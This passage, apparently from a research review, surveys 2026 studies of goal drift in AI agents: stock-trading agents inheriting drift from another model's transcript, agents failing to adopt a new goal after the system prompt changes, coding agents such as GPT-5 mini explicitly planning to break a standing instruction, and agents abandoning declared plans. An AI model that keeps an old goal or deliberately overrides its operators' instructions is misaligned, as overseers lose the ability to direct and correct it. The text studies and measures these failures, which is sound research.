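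Next, the researchers kept the incoming messages but replaced every agent reply and tool call with a nonsense sentence. The more nonsense the record contained, the higher the drift. This shows that agents imitate their records, but it doesn't show that they pick up a rival goal by imitation, because an agent that copies nonsense can't trade at all and gets the maximum drift score whatever its goal. Most of the correlations between this test and the original drift were also not statistically significant. The researchers call the result "only suggestive" but later describe pattern-matching as the primary mechanism.

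In a third test, which is closer to the question, each model continued a record written by the other. GPT-4o mini drifted less, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the wrong shares for the first time. The differences were usually not significant, and a large gap between the models remained.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, took up that third test with newer models. They used a score that reflects how the money is invested at a given step:

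$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{money in line with the goal} - \text{money against it}}{\text{total budget}}$$

An agent with 60% of its portfolio in line with its assigned goal, 20% against it and 20% in cash scores 0.3. The agent can bring its score back to zero by correcting its portfolio, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

With profit as the goal, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B all showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then gave each model the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let it trade for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini that doesn't reason before answering mostly took actions that increased the drift. Only the two GPT-5 models recovered consistently. This second test used a single GPT-4o mini transcript, and most models' results varied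 a lot between runs.

None of these models had GPT-4o mini's activations, so anything they inherited came from the text. It could have been a habit of buying certain shares, the impression that the fund had changed its policy, or a portfolio that was awkward to unwind. In a related test, the GPT-4o mini record included 32 steps of cutting emissions, after which the goal became profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps of taking over. Most of the others put new money into profitable shares but didn't sell the old ones, so they scored as drifting even though they had the right goal.

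Some of the drift came from the wording of the prompt. When Menon and colleagues told the agent explicitly that it had to use its whole budget, including shares it already held, GPT-5-mini's recovery went from imperfect to consistent. Other models improved a little or not at all, and Gemini did slightly worse.

In their *goal reversal* test, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps, then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal and ran ten more steps. They counted the agent as having switched if its average drift from the profit goal exceeded 0.8. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently failed to switch, although Sonnet usually did when it could reason first.

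An agent that keeps pursuing a goal no longer in its instructions picks that goal up again from the record of its past trades and the reasons given for them. Every later token's activations depend on the system prompt, so after the edit the model has to process the whole record again under the new goal, and only what it wrote down survives from its computation under the old prompt. The test can't show whether the model overlooks the new instruction or deliberately gives it less weight than the record. The pressure from the emails was also reversed at the switch, so during the last ten steps they favoured profit too.

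A general tendency to obey the system prompt doesn't explain which models resist inherited drift. When a user message directly contradicted the prompt, both GPT-5 models followed the prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it was among the worst at resisting inherited drift. The Gemini models mostly obeyed the user. Inherited drift also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over a record that GPT-4o mini had produced under pressure.

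### Instructions that lose to other values

The clearest evidence of an outweighed goal comes from programming. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave agents twelve coding tasks in random order and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In one version, the agent was told to export user records without anonymising them, and in some runs comments in the code warned about privacy. GPT-5 mini broke the instruction almost every time when the comments were present, but never when they were absent. Both sets of runs had twelve tasks, so episode length can't explain the difference.

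GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely drifted the other way, from privacy towards usefulness. Saebo and colleagues infer from this that the models hold some values more strongly than others. The asymmetry alone doesn't show that a more strongly held value outweighed the instruction, because a model that forgot the instruction would fall back on its usual habits, which probably include protecting personal data.

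The agents' messages are more informative. GPT-5 mini was told to favour speed over security checks, but by the ninth task it had broken this instruction in all ten runs. A second model read its messages and judged that it had explicitly planned the violations. An agent must still remember a rule to plan to break it. Violations also rose over time in some runs without any comments, but the second model found no sign of intent in those runs, so forgetting or habit is a more likely cause.

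The rise over time under pressure could have two causes. As the agent works, it reads more warnings, and its record also fills up with its own violations. Researchers could separate these effects by replacing the earlier violations with compliant code and leaving the warnings in place.

### Plans that agents write and don't follow

An agent can also keep its goal and depart from its plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. A program checked whether the agent carried out every step of the plan in order, allowing extra actions in between. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, as a range across the three models.

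| Tasks | All plans | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 21.5–27.4 | 36.5–49.6 | 4.8–21.4 | 0.0–1.2 |
| Real websites (Mind2Web) | 28.2–44.6 | 24.8–39.2 | 13.4–31.2 | 8.6–12.7 |
| Software faults (SWE-bench) | 12.1–25.4 | 13.3–25.6 | 4.1–15.5 | 5.6–21.2 |
| Simulated websites (WebArena) | 42.2–67.9 | 59.1–68.7 | 39.7–64.1 | 18.4–52.3 |

Agents keep longer plans whole less often, but those plans also have more steps to miss. If an agent keeps each step with probability $p$, it keeps a whole plan of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. On Mind2Web, Qwen3.6 kept 31.5% of plans with four or five steps, which fits $p \approx 0.77$. The same $p$ predicts about 19% for six or seven steps and 10% for eight to ten, close to the measured 17.9% and 8.6%. These figures are therefore no evidence that the plan fades as the episode goes on. On the household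 tasks, the same model's success fell from 36.5% to 9.5%, where the formula predicts 23%, so something else must contribute there. Longer plans may be worse, or the agent may run out of steps.

Missing a step can also be sensible. An agent that plans to search three drawers for a mug should stop if it finds the mug in the first. In Oota and colleagues' household tasks, software that made the agent follow a fixed plan raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 48% to 56% and Qwen3.6's from 54% to 55%. Software that let them revise the plan after each step raised their success rates to 63% and 66%. Judging whether an agent has kept to a plan is also difficult. The program's judgments matched those of two human judges only modestly, and the two humans agreed no better with each other. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) lists distinguishing acceptable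 adaptation from drift as an open problem.

The choice of reference plan can by itself produce measured drift. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) reports that a game-playing agent went from never abandoning its plan to always abandoning it when it lost an external store of commitments. But without the store, the agent never saw the plan it was scored against. The result without the store comes from two runs, and no agent in the study completed a level.

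### Losing track of the world

An agent may also keep its goal and plan but act on a false belief about its situation. In *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had to collect a set number of valid items. They often succeeded when the target was 50, but in only three of nine runs per condition when it was 100. An agent that stops early may have abandoned the target, or may wrongly believe it has reached it.

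Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, tested whether an agent's memory of the world becomes inaccurate before its actions become invalid. Their agents solved puzzles, navigated rooms and chained tool calls while keeping a written memory of the world. After each action, one model call updated the memory, and another read it before choosing the next action. A simulator held the true state. They counted the memory as having failed at the step where its agreement with the true state, averaged over a short window, fell below one half, and compared that step with the step of the first invalid action.

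In runs that failed near the limit of what the agent could handle, the memory failed first in 71% to 78% of cases and the action failed first in at most 3%. The memory failed a median of two steps before the action. It was 79% to 88% accurate three steps before the first invalid action, and 37% to 46% accurate at that action.

The order of the failures is consistent with bad memory causing bad actions, which is plausible because the agent chooses its actions from the memory. The order doesn't prove this, since a puzzle that has become too complicated could damage both. Song and Cai could test the causal link by correcting the memory one step before the expected failure. Because the memory is text, the study provides no direct evidence about the network's activations, which could still represent the world correctly when the text is inaccurate.

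In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), a model given all the evidence it needed still failed 36 of 306 questions. Judges attributed 16 of those failures to outdated information, but they could not agree on why the model had used the outdated value.

### Adding activations to the same episodes

No published study appears to have measured a model's activations during the trading or coding episodes described here. Arghal and colleagues measured behaviour and activations together, but their main experiments gave the agent no record in which drift could build up.

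The closest measurement covers prompts in general rather than goals specifically. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gave models two different prompts followed by the same human-written text and measured the difference between the resulting activations. Beyond the first layers of trained models, this difference shrank roughly in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$ after $t$ tokens, with $\alpha$ between 0.55 and 0.7. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the difference after 1,000 tokens is about a quarter of what it was after 100. This may not show that goals fade, because the models had little need for the prompt while processing the text that followed. Attention may retrieve an instruction only when a decision depends on it, as with the stored rhymes. Xiang also found that increasing attention to an instruction made models follow it more often, though they tended to repeat its wording.

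Activations can contain information that is not obvious from an agent's text. *Claim Laundering* (2026) used a probe to detect whether an agent's last action on a phone had taken effect. The probe scored 0.77 to 0.80, where guessing gives 0.5, and a classifier that read only the text scored 0.59. A similar probe trained on artificial examples scored only 0.63 on real screens, so a goal probe would need training on episodes like those it will be used on. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) has a suitable procedure, though it is designed to predict failure. It replays stored transcripts through the model, reads the activations after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, and compares a probe on these activations with one given only the transcript's length.

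Goal reversal would be a good place to start, because Qwen3-235B fails it and has public weights. Researchers could run the model on the same trading record under both system prompts and compare its activations just before each trade. If the activations are nearly identical, information about the new goal isn't reaching the decision. If they clearly differ but the model buys the same shares, the information is reaching that point, but either the record outweighs it or the model doesn't use it. Amplifying the difference would then show whether it can affect the trade. Repeating the comparison with 1, 5, 10 and 15 steps of history would show whether the difference shrinks as the record grows, or stays constant while the record outweighs it more often.
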